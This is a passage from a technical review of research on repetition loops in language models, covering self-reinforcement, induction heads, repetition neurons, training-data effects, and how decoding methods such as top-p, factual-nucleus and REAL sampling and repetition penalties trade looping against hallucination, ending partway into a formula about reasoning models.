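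Semantic entropy could have fallen without the model becoming more confident. The 25 other answers started from the original prompt and did not contain the earlier false claim, and many may not have mentioned the later one. If 24 of them did not mention it and one supported it, its semantic entropy would be 0.168 nats, almost exactly the average for Qwen3 8B's later claims. The comparison also covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer have even lower entropy, the method could still tell them apart from false ones, provided its threshold also fell as the answer went on.

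## Why does a model repeat itself, and is uncertainty the cause?

Language models repeat themselves because they have learned to copy from earlier text, and each copy makes another one more probable. This explains why loops continue, but not why they start. Ivgi and colleagues attribute the start to missing knowledge, which fits some loops well, such as when a model runs out of answers for a list and starts repeating items. Other loops begin in ordinary prose, when the model already assigns a high probability to the next word.

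### How a loop sustains itself

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the rate is 0.02%. For *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on this collection. With greedy decoding, the model often got stuck on one sentence. In one sample, it described a crater on the Moon and then stated the crater's location over and over.

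To study repetition, researchers repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the text to the model and recorded the probability of every token. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

More than 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable the second time it appeared. Their probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. In sentences that were more probable to begin with, it rose faster and soon levelled off at a high value. Xu and colleagues call this *self-reinforcement*.

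Under greedy decoding, a loop continues as long as each token of the next copy is the most probable one. Random sampling can break the loop, but is less likely to as the repeated tokens become more probable. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the chance of producing the whole sentence again is 35%. If each has a probability of 99%, the chance is 90%.

Repeating the random strings also made the model more likely to repeat them again, so the effect does not depend on a missing fact. But Xu and colleagues wrote the repetitions into the text themselves, so this experiment can't show why a model first repeats a sentence. They suggest that greedy decoding starts loops because it produces highly probable sentences, and repetition reinforces those most strongly.

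Missing knowledge could still matter when the model starts a new sentence. Once it has written "The South", the earlier sentence makes "Crater" very probable, but after a full stop there are many possible openings. If the model knows nothing else about the crater, it might start the old sentence again. This is an inference that Xu and colleagues did not test.

### The parts of a model that copy

Part of this copying comes from *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a list contains "Ceres, Pallas, Vesta" and the model has just written "Pallas" again, an induction head makes "Vesta" more probable.

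Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B by feeding it random sequences that repeated four times. When a text began to loop, they switched off the 3% of heads that matched earlier text most strongly, which sharply reduced looping. Switching off random heads also reduced looping somewhat, and switching off more induction heads made it rise again. Induction heads therefore contribute to loops, but looping doesn't depend on them in a simple way.

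Other work looked at *neurons*, the small units in the layers between the attention heads. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models. For every neuron, they measured how much its average activity changed from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on.

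Setting these neurons' activity to zero removed the repetition from up to 25% of looping texts, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui attribute about 30% of the problem to these neurons and leave the cause of the other 70% open. Increasing the neurons' activity in texts that did not loop caused more loops than doing the same to random neurons, although the random neurons also caused many. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the change.

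Both groups of researchers intervened where the repetition began, so their results mainly concern what keeps a loop going. Hiraoka and Inui also selected neurons based on how those neurons responded to repetition. This method would pick out neurons that react to a loop even if something else had started it.

The copying mechanism also helps with *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise patterns such as "XHXH". Switching off the top 3% of induction heads lowered the share of patterns it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off those in the middle layers lowered it by no more than 7 points and still reduced looping.

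### Loops that begin with confidence

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon tested whether all repetition works the same way. They took 16,000 sentences from Pythia's training text, the Pile, and kept the first 50 characters of each. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continued these openings for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. It repeated itself in 82% of cases, although the openings were ordinary prose and did not ask for a list or a particular fact.

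The rate was 99% for the 70-million-parameter model and 83% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which was tested on a smaller set of 1,000 openings. The two larger models repeated less than the smallest, but the rate did not fall any further between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Mahaut and Franzon then compared two ways of getting a model to repeat the same text. In the natural condition, the model received the prose that had led to the loop. In the prompted condition, it received only the looping text, written out twice, and continued the pattern.

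The natural loops had high probability and low entropy from the first cycle. In the prompted condition, probability started much lower and then rose steeply, while entropy fell quickly after the second cycle. By the end, the model was nearly certain of the next token in both conditions.

The two conditions also involved different attention heads. In natural loops, most heads contributed a little to the repetition, and none strongly counteracted it. In prompted repetition, a few heads accounted for most of the repetition, while others increasingly favoured tokens that would have broken the pattern. Two heads were active in both conditions, but in natural loops they peaked only at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may start through a different mechanism and then trigger ordinary copying once the text contains enough repetition.

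Top-p sampling also affected the two conditions differently. When the prompt contained several cycles, prompted repetition usually continued with the same words, even at high values of p. Natural loops often continued too, but with different words. For one prompt advertising a film download, greedy decoding repeated an advertisement for *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*, while sampling at p = 0.2 produced one for a Justice League film.

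This is fairly good evidence that repetition has more than one mechanism, at least in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The two conditions looked much more alike in the smallest Pythia, and Mahaut and Franzon had to run the largest one at reduced numerical precision. The difference in initial probability is also partly a result of the design, because the repeated text in the natural condition was the model's own most probable continuation of that prompt. The same text would tend to be less probable without the preceding prose. The design doesn't explain why the natural loops had such high probabilities in absolute terms.

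### Can a confident model be uncertain?

These results raise an objection to the uncertainty hypothesis. If the model was already confident on the first cycle, before it had anything to copy, it is unclear in what sense it was uncertain.

As a partial answer, Ivgi and colleagues suggest that choosing a fallback may itself raise the scores of the tokens that carry it out, so a model's probabilities may not reflect its uncertainty. The uncertainty would then come before the fallback, and the fallback would cause the low entropy.

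This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because high entropy before a loop would support it but low entropy would not count against it. The openings that Mahaut and Franzon used also have no set of correct answers, unlike Ivgi and colleagues' list questions, so it is unclear what a model would need to know to continue them properly.

Studies of the moments before a loop give mixed results. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three instruction-tuned models. Only a few percent of the responses ended in loops. The researchers marked the start of each loop where the repeated text first appeared, and tested which signals could warn of a loop before that point. They set each alarm to go off in about 5% of responses that did not loop.

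The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop, counting only looping responses that set off an alarm. The last row is for a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise approaching loops from the model's internal activity.

| Signal | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Unusually low entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Probe of internal activity | 66% | 59% | 26% |

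De Negri and colleagues found that alarms triggered by low entropy gave less warning of repetition than random alarms, because the model's confidence rose only after the text had begun to repeat. This result differs from the natural loops in Pythia, but the study used tuned models and random sampling. It also did not test an alarm for unusually high entropy, which would have tested the uncertainty hypothesis more directly. In reasoning models, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports clusters of high-entropy tokens such as "Wait" before loops, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes fairly normal probabilities when a loop begins.

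In two of the three models, the probes often found signs of a loop before it started. But De Negri and colleagues trained the probes to predict loops, not to detect missing knowledge. Some of the signal may be the length of the response, since loops in Apertus and Llama usually began after a normal answer would have ended. On new kinds of prompts, the Llama probe gave its first alarm before the loop only 20% of the time.

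A decisive test would have to measure which facts a model lacks before it starts looping, without relying on next-token probabilities. Researchers could question the model directly to find out which facts it has, as Simhi and colleagues did. They could then give it prompts of the same length and format, some about facts it has and some about facts it lacks. If uncertainty causes loops, they should be much rarer when the model has the facts.

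A second step could build on Ferrando and colleagues' work on unfamiliar names. Researchers could check whether the model's internal signal for an unfamiliar subject is stronger just before a loop than at the same point in an answer that doesn't loop. They could then strengthen or weaken that signal and see whether the number of loops changes. If it doesn't, and if loops are just as common in answers about familiar subjects, missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. None of these studies ran the full test.

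### Repetition in the training text

A rival explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as the share of word pairs that had already appeared in a text:

1 − (number of different pairs / total number of pairs)

For example, "the cat sat the cat sat" has five word pairs, of which three are different, so it scores 40%.

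Researchers sorted each of five text collections into six parts, from least to most repetitive, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, with more than ten times as much repetition as their training data. This correlation may not be causal, because the most repetitive texts may also differ in subject or style.

Li and colleagues then changed the training. When a phrase appeared more than once in a passage, they hid its occurrences from the model's attention 60% of the time, so the model had to predict the next words without them. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table gives the share of repeated word pairs in the models' output with greedy decoding.

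| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47% | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| FreeLaw (legal documents) | 52% | 39% | 10% | 3% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 74% | 63% | 25% | 5% |

The control shows that the improvement did not come just from making training harder. But *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 22.0 to 28.3 on Wikitext-103, while hiding random tokens raised it to 23.5. Some of the copying that the model failed to learn was therefore useful.

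The experiment did not remove any repetition from the training text. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but it often couldn't use their earlier appearances to do so. The result is therefore stronger evidence that loops come from learning to copy than that they depend on how much repetition the training data contains. Li and colleagues consider self-reinforcement a by-product of learning to copy, which helps a model stay on topic. In support, they found that hiding a word's earlier appearances made the word clearly less probable if it was tied to the topic of the text, but not if it was repeated for grammatical reasons.

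They also tuned Llama 2 7B on different sets of instructions. Before tuning, 48% of the word pairs in its output were repeats. This fell to 15% after tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, but rose to 54% after tuning on instructions built from Wikitext-103, which were nearly twice as repetitive as Alpaca. A mixture of the two gave 42%. The datasets differ in other ways, but the result supports the earlier suggestion that instruction tuning reduces loops because its example answers rarely contain them.

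The training-data and uncertainty accounts are compatible. Training could explain why a model has a strong tendency to copy, and missing knowledge could explain when it copies instead of continuing some other way. Li and colleagues did not check whether their models had the relevant facts, so their results can't rule this out. They also did not check whether the text that replaced the loops was true. If it contained more false claims where the models lacked knowledge, that would support the idea that repetition and hallucination are alternative responses to the same problem.

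The results conflict more directly with the claim that a model's strength determines how it fails. The tuned versions of Llama 2 had the same size and pretraining, yet their repetition ranged from 15% to 54%. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but fell less after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Vera Zúñiga found that model families trained on the same collection of text looped differently, so training text is not the whole explanation either. However, that comparison cannot refute a training experiment.

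### Loops in recent models

Loops occur in newer instruction-tuned models as well as old base models. Lazaridis and colleagues found them in all four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. In a *tight loop*, the model repeats a short phrase word for word. In a *soft loop*, the model keeps numbering a list but gives the same answer for every new entry, as in the list of constellations that ended with 41 lines of "Volans". The smallest model, E2B, looped in seven out of eight attempts at that list with its chain of thought turned off.

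They then tried to stop the loops by changing a few parts of each model. To choose the parts, they estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the looping token, then tested the best candidates on complete answers. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output stopped every loop on the prompts used to find that neuron. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or *experts*, they switched off three experts instead.

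The table compares those results with a second set of prompts and random seeds that played no part in choosing the changes.

| Model | Parts changed | Loops on original prompts (of 128) | Loops on new prompts (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

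The single-neuron change therefore worked well only on the prompts that Lazaridis and colleagues had used to select it. On the new prompts, it removed five loops and introduced three, and fewer answers ended naturally. Changing a second neuron worked better, but the model then left out more of the correct items. Switching off the three most important neurons in E2B had left four loops, which suggests that other neurons can take over.

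The evidence is strongest for E4B, where changing three neurons worked much better than changing three random ones. In the 26B model, the chosen experts did no better than random ones. The ranking of neurons also varied between loops, even for the same prompt, so probably no single neuron or fixed circuit causes all loops.

The new prompts also allow a rough comparison of known and unknown facts. Four asked for constellations, Pokémon, and the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, rewording requests that had caused loops. The unedited models looped in 46 of 256 answers to these four. The other two prompts asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and none of the 128 answers looped.

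List length cannot explain this difference, because there are more chemical elements than constellations, and *Firefly* has only 14 episodes. The models probably know the states and elements better, which fits the uncertainty hypothesis. But the comparison covers only six prompts, and Lazaridis and colleagues chose four of them because earlier versions caused loops. They also did not separately test which items each model knew.

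With output limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the changes still reduced loops in the two smaller models. In the two larger ones, they mostly replaced exact loops with doom looping, or endless self-correction. Lazaridis and colleagues note that suppressing repetition does not give a model a fact it lacks.

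## Does changing the decoding method remove the failure or replace it?

Random sampling makes a model repeat itself less, but it also tends to cause more factual errors. Some decoding methods reduce repetition with little loss of accuracy by limiting randomness where a wrong choice would make a statement false. But if a model has run out of correct items and can't stop, it can avoid repetition only by inventing something.

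### Loops, incoherence and top-p sampling

Before top-p sampling, decoding methods commonly looked for the most probable text. *Beam search* does this by extending several candidate continuations at once and keeping the most probable ones. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With 32 candidates, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the most probable output it found was to stop immediately, so it produced no text.

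Sampling from all the tokens failed differently, by producing nonsense. The text called the unicorns "Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted a made-up professor talking nonsensically about them. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a substantial share of the probability. Even if that share were only 1% at each step, a 200-token text would have an 87% chance of containing at least one of these tokens, and the model would then have to continue from it.

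Top-p sampling excludes most low-probability tokens, usually leaving between one and a thousand candidates, depending on how predictable the next word is. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests on 5,000 passages, it matched the probability of human writing more closely than the other methods did and largely avoided both loops and incoherence. But they did not check whether the statements in the passages were true, so false statements could have replaced some of the loops.

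### Fewer repetitions, fewer correct answers

Ivgi and colleagues tested this on TriviaFacts by sampling five lists per question from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at each of several temperatures. At higher temperatures, the model repeated itself less, hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. The same happened with two smaller Pythia models, and when p was raised in top-p sampling. The trend with model size described earlier also held at a temperature of 0.5. Some of the increase in hallucinations follows from the fixed list length, because a full list with fewer repetitions and correct answers has more lines left for hallucinations.

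Ivgi and colleagues explain the loss of correct answers with the example of a correct token that has a probability of 51%. Greedy decoding always chooses it, while sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it 49% of the time. Sampling can also find a correct token that greedy decoding would miss, but if the model's probabilities are reliable, sampling chooses the correct token less often on average.

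The four birthplaces from the earlier decoding example show why. Suppose the model is well calibrated, so that Tokyo, with a probability of 50%, is the right answer in half of such cases. Greedy decoding is then right 50% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is right with a probability of

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

| Decoding method | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% |
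| Temperature 0.5 | 43% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 38% |
| Temperature 1 | 36.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 31% |

If all four cities were equally likely, every method would be right 25% of the time. Decoding therefore affects accuracy most when a model has partial knowledge. It doesn't affect accuracy on the Tanemura prompt, where every title is false, although it can change how many different titles the model invents. If the most probable answer is a popular misconception, sampling may be more accurate than greedy decoding.

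If sampling misses Earth on line 3 of a list, Earth can still appear on line 4, so the 51% example is probably not the whole explanation. A wrong item might also make correct items less likely later in the list, but Ivgi and colleagues did not test this.

### Limiting randomness within a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured factual errors and repetition together. They gave five models, all trained on the same data, 16,000 true and false sentences to continue. Their main error rate is the share of names and other specific entities in the output that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. It agreed well with an expert's judgements but less well with a majority vote that included two other annotators.

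The table shows the results for the true sentences.

| Parameters | Errors, greedy | Errors, top-p 0.9 | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 49% | 64% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 357 million | 43% | 57% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 40% | 52% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28% | 41% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | 21% | 33% | 16% | 0.1% |

Top-p sampling almost eliminated repetition but raised the error rate by 12 to 15 points at every model size. In one example, the largest model received a sentence about shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer. With greedy decoding, it repeated an estimate of the number of new cases. With top-p sampling, it wrote that an oxygen mask was one of the more popular treatments for the disease.

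Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *REAL Sampling* that the error rate covers only the first sentence the model generates. Most loops become visible later. The results therefore show that sampling makes text less accurate, but they don't show that the new errors appear where the loops would have been. The measure may also favour greedy decoding, because a sentence that reuses names from a true prompt will usually match the Wikipedia article.

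Even with greedy decoding, the largest model got about a fifth of the entities wrong, so randomness is not the only source of error. For example, the model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar novels.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Many openings can lead to a true statement, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", only a few continuations are true. Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, therefore lowers p as each sentence goes on:

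pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p falls, and ω is the lowest value p can reach. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

The table compares decoding methods for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Diversity is the number of different four-token sequences across ten continuations, relative to the length of the text. Greedy decoding always has low diversity because it produces the same continuation every time.

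| Decoding method | Errors | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2 | 39.3% | 16.1% | 0.38 |

The last setting halved repetition compared with greedy decoding and left the error rate almost unchanged. It did about as well on the false prompts. Settings that reduced repetition further caused more errors, so the method improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

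With λ = 0.5 and no lower limit on p, the model repeated itself as often as with greedy decoding. Resetting p at the start of each sentence cut repetition from 33.1% to 17.8%, and the error rate fell slightly, from 39.9% to 39.3%. A little randomness at the start of a sentence can apparently break a loop without changing the names and dates that come later.

Further training helped more than changing the decoding method did. Lee and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia sentences, adding the article's title to each one, and had them learn only from the second half of each sentence. With top-p sampling, the largest model's error rate then fell from 33% to 18%, and its repetition stayed at 0.1%. Both figures are better than those for greedy decoding of the original model. The test also used Wikipedia, so the gain may be smaller on other subjects.

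### A guessing game with images

In *Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?*, Chaudhary, Tsani and colleagues (2022) found a similar trade-off in a very different task. A small model looked at a photograph and asked five yes-or-no questions to identify a secret object in it. Mentioning an object that was not in the photograph counted as a hallucination.

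| Decoding method | Correct guesses | Hallucinated objects | Games with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm-it | 51% | 15% | 30% |
| Beam search | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Greedy | 47% | 18% | 36% |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 47% | 18% | 32% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 43% | 27% | 8% |

When Chaudhary and colleagues varied the settings of top-p sampling in a question-asking game, the most accurate setting produced the fewest hallucinations but the most repetition. Repeated questions waste turns, but in this game they did less harm than questions about objects that weren't there.

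*Confirm-it* did better than greedy decoding and beam search on all three measures. It generates several questions by beam search and picks the one that would best confirm the model's current guess about the object. This choice uses information that the next-token probabilities alone do not provide. *Confirm-it* still repeated questions much more often than top-k or unrestricted sampling did.

The model was given the photograph, so its hallucinations did not come from missing facts about the world. The trade-off between repetition and hallucination can therefore appear even when the model fails to use the information available to it.

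### Separating missing knowledge from free choice

Top-p sampling with a fixed p uses the same threshold whether entropy is high because the model lacks a fact or because many continuations are equally good. REAL sampling is designed to lower p only when the model lacks a fact.

The method relies on comparing models of different sizes. If a model is unsure who wrote a film's screenplay, a larger model will probably be surer. If it is choosing how to begin the next sentence, a larger model will have almost as many good options. Chang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model to predict how entropy falls as Pythia models grow, and to estimate what it would be in an infinitely large model. They then set

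p = exp(−(H − H∞) / T)

where H is the predicted entropy of the model in use, H∞ is the estimate for an infinitely large one, and T controls how cautious the method is.

Suppose T is 2 and the entropy is 2 nats both for the screenwriter's name and for the start of a new sentence. If H∞ is 0.5 for the name, p is 0.47, so the model can choose only from its top few candidates. If H∞ is 1.8 for the start of the sentence, p is 0.90.

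On Lee and colleagues' test, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had an error rate of 38.9% with REAL sampling and 40.2% with top-p sampling at p = 0.6. REAL sampling also reduced repetition from 3.7% to 3.4%, but diversity was slightly lower. People who compared 100 continuations rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of judgements and top-p sampling more factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the other judgements were ties.

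Chang and colleagues report a few settings in which REAL sampling made slightly fewer entity errors than greedy decoding and produced more varied text. This is a counterexample to the idea that randomness always reduces accuracy, but the difference is small and depends on a single measure of error.

Greedy decoding can do worse than sampling because it chooses one token at a time and may miss the most probable answer. If a model gives "Boston" a probability of 35% and "San" 40%, divided equally between San Diego and San Jose, greedy decoding writes "San" and then names a city with a probability of only 20%. Chang and colleagues did not establish whether this explains their result.

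### Penalising repetition directly

Another approach makes repeated tokens less probable. A *repetition penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. A *frequency penalty* subtracts more each time the token appears. Subtracting α from a token's score multiplies its probability by e^(−α) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

A frequency penalty can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Suppose someone asks which planet has the Great Red Spot, and the model gives Jupiter, the correct answer, a probability of 80%. The table shows the effect of a frequency penalty of 0.6 if the text has already mentioned Jupiter but not the other two planets in the table.

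| Earlier mentions of Jupiter | Jupiter | Saturn | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% | 15% |

After three mentions, greedy decoding answers "Saturn", although nothing has changed in the model's knowledge.

Ivgi and colleagues left repetition penalties for future work, and there is little direct evidence that these penalties cause factual errors. The closest evidence comes from grammar correction, where most of the output should copy the input. In examples from *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), a high repetition penalty made a model replace "in spite of" with "despite" and "criminal life" with "criminal lifestyle". The original wording was acceptable in these cases, but so were the replacements. In one example, the model left a wrong preposition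 uncorrected when the penalty was lower.

Penalties can suppress tokens that ordinary text needs and still fail to stop loops. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes how a strong repetition penalty can prevent a model from using spaces and full stops. A frequency penalty causes a similar problem in long texts because it grows each time a token appears. At a setting of 0.3, a comma that has appeared 50 times has its probability divided by more than three million before the probabilities are rescaled. With this setting and greedy decoding, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then began repeating another.

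Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty based on file compression. A compressor can store a copied passage as a short reference to its earlier appearance, so a long repeated string takes up little space. Their method lowers the scores of tokens that would make recent text easier to compress. It therefore penalizes a token that continues a long copied string more heavily than one that repeats a common word.

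In the reported experiments, a more selective penalty let reasoning models use greedy decoding without loops or any loss of ability, while the standard penalties still allowed loops, in some cases in 4% or more of outputs. The method may fail when the user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times. The results also don't show what happens when the model lacks the facts for an answer.

### Temperature in newer models

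Some developers advise against low temperatures because they can cause loops. Google's guidance for Gemini 3, quoted by Fan and colleagues, recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause "looping or degraded performance", especially in complex maths and reasoning. Ginart and colleagues say the usual recommendation for the open reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ is a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7. They add that recent chat models without long reasoning mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding.

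In newer tests, reducing loops does not consistently cause more hallucinations. If it always did, this advice would make the models less truthful.

The largest study is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which ran 35 open models eight times at each of four temperatures. The models answered questions about supplied documents, some of which were about things the documents never mentioned. Loops were rare with 32,000 tokens of documents. With 128,000 or more, they were up to 48 times as common at a temperature of 0 as at 1.0. The study counted any response that reached the output limit as a loop, so some of the counted loops may have been long answers that did not repeat.

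The study also compared a temperature of 0 with three higher temperatures in 90 cases, and the counts suggest that 0 slightly reduces invented answers. It gave the lowest rate of invention in 42 cases, nearly twice the 22 or 23 expected if temperature made no difference. The study reports that a higher temperature gave the lowest rate in the other 48 and concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination, but one of the three higher settings would have the lowest rate in about 68 cases by chance. The difference between settings is usually small. For DeepSeek V3.1 with 128,000 tokens of documents, the rate rose from 7.7% at a temperature of 0 to 9.8% at 1.0.

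Other results on temperature are mixed. Fan and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect in *HalluHard*. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), descriptions of molecules by Llama 3.1 8B became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano on rewriting personal documents. The average number of detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 at a temperature of 0 to 1.80 at 1.0, but the number varied so much between cases that the fall could easily be chance. With safeguards in place, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

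The direction of the effect can also depend on the subject. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of Llama 2-Chat 7B's responses that contained at least one false statement, shown in the table below.

| Subject | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 69% | 80% |
| Science | 49% | 50% |
| Open-domain questions | 77% | 75% |
| Finance | 69% | 63% |
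| Education | 72% | 61% |

The study attributes this pattern to a difference between specialist and open-ended questions. For ChatGPT, most differences were small, except for a 6-point fall in education.

Temperature may matter less in these models than in Pythia because instruction tuning often concentrates probability on fewer tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 98%, sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it 2% of the time, compared with 49% in Ivgi and colleagues' example. The newer tests did not measure this concentration. Most of them also let the model decline to answer or give a short reply, so it did not have to replace a repeated item with a new one.

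### When the trade is forced

If a model has named all eight planets and the decoding method prevents it from repeating a name, it must hallucinate unless it stops or changes the subject. This would be true whether the repetition came from missing knowledge, a habit of copying or anything else. The increase in hallucinations on TriviaFacts is therefore weak evidence that repetition and hallucination share a cause.

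When a penalty rules out repeated names, whether the model stops or invents a new name depends on which is more probable. Suppose that, after the eighth planet, a tuned model gives repeated names a total probability of 60%, the end marker 25% and new names 15%. The penalty raises the probability of stopping to 62.5%, so greedy decoding ends the list. If a base model instead gives the end marker 1% and new names 39%, the same penalty makes it invent a name 97.5% of the time when it samples. Researchers could test this prediction on Ivgi and colleagues' lists by adding a repetition penalty and comparing base models with their tuned versions.

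When a model loops even though it could have continued correctly, changing the decoding method can remove the loop without causing a hallucination. Many loops in ordinary prose are probably of this kind, since self-reinforcement can sustain them even when the model isn't missing a fact. Factual-nucleus sampling, for example, can break a loop by changing how a sentence begins while keeping the model's best guess about a name or date. If the model only partly knows a fact, a decoding method can reduce errors by choosing the most probable answer. If the model doesn't know the fact at all, better decoding can at most make it more likely to say so.

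## Do reasoning models bring loops back?

Reasoning models often loop more than instruction-tuned models from the same family, even though they solve harder problems. Training a model to reason at length can bring back loops that instruction tuning had mostly removed, unless developers also train it to avoid them. Larger reasoning models usually loop less than smaller ones.

### Loops in competition maths

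In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped under greedy decoding, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

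Several of the models came from *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from chains of thought written by a larger teacher. The table shows the share of responses that looped under greedy decoding.

| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 students and their teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

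The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses, while the teacher model it learned from looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what the student learned. Better training could reduce those errors, which makes them a form of epistemic uncertainty.

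Most of the models also looped more on problems they found difficult. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest. This fits the uncertainty hypothesis, but Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often solved an easy problem and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present the answer, so the lack of an answer doesn't explain those loops.

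The same study compared some reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, some instruction-tuned versions barely looped, even though the threshold for counting a loop was lower for them (10 appearances instead of 20). Two other instruction-tuned models looped noticeably, but their reasoning counterparts looped more.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of a loop. If a ten-token sequence had to appear only ten times to count as a loop, the rate for QwQ-32B would rise from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that met only this looser standard and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

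### When restarting is the easiest step

How could uncertainty about the next step turn into repetition? Pipis and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. Suppose a reasoning problem has n different situations, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. In the training text, the correct step follows with probability 1 − p, and with probability p the writer goes back and restarts. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Training then minimises the average loss

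−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (1/n) × Σ log qᵢ

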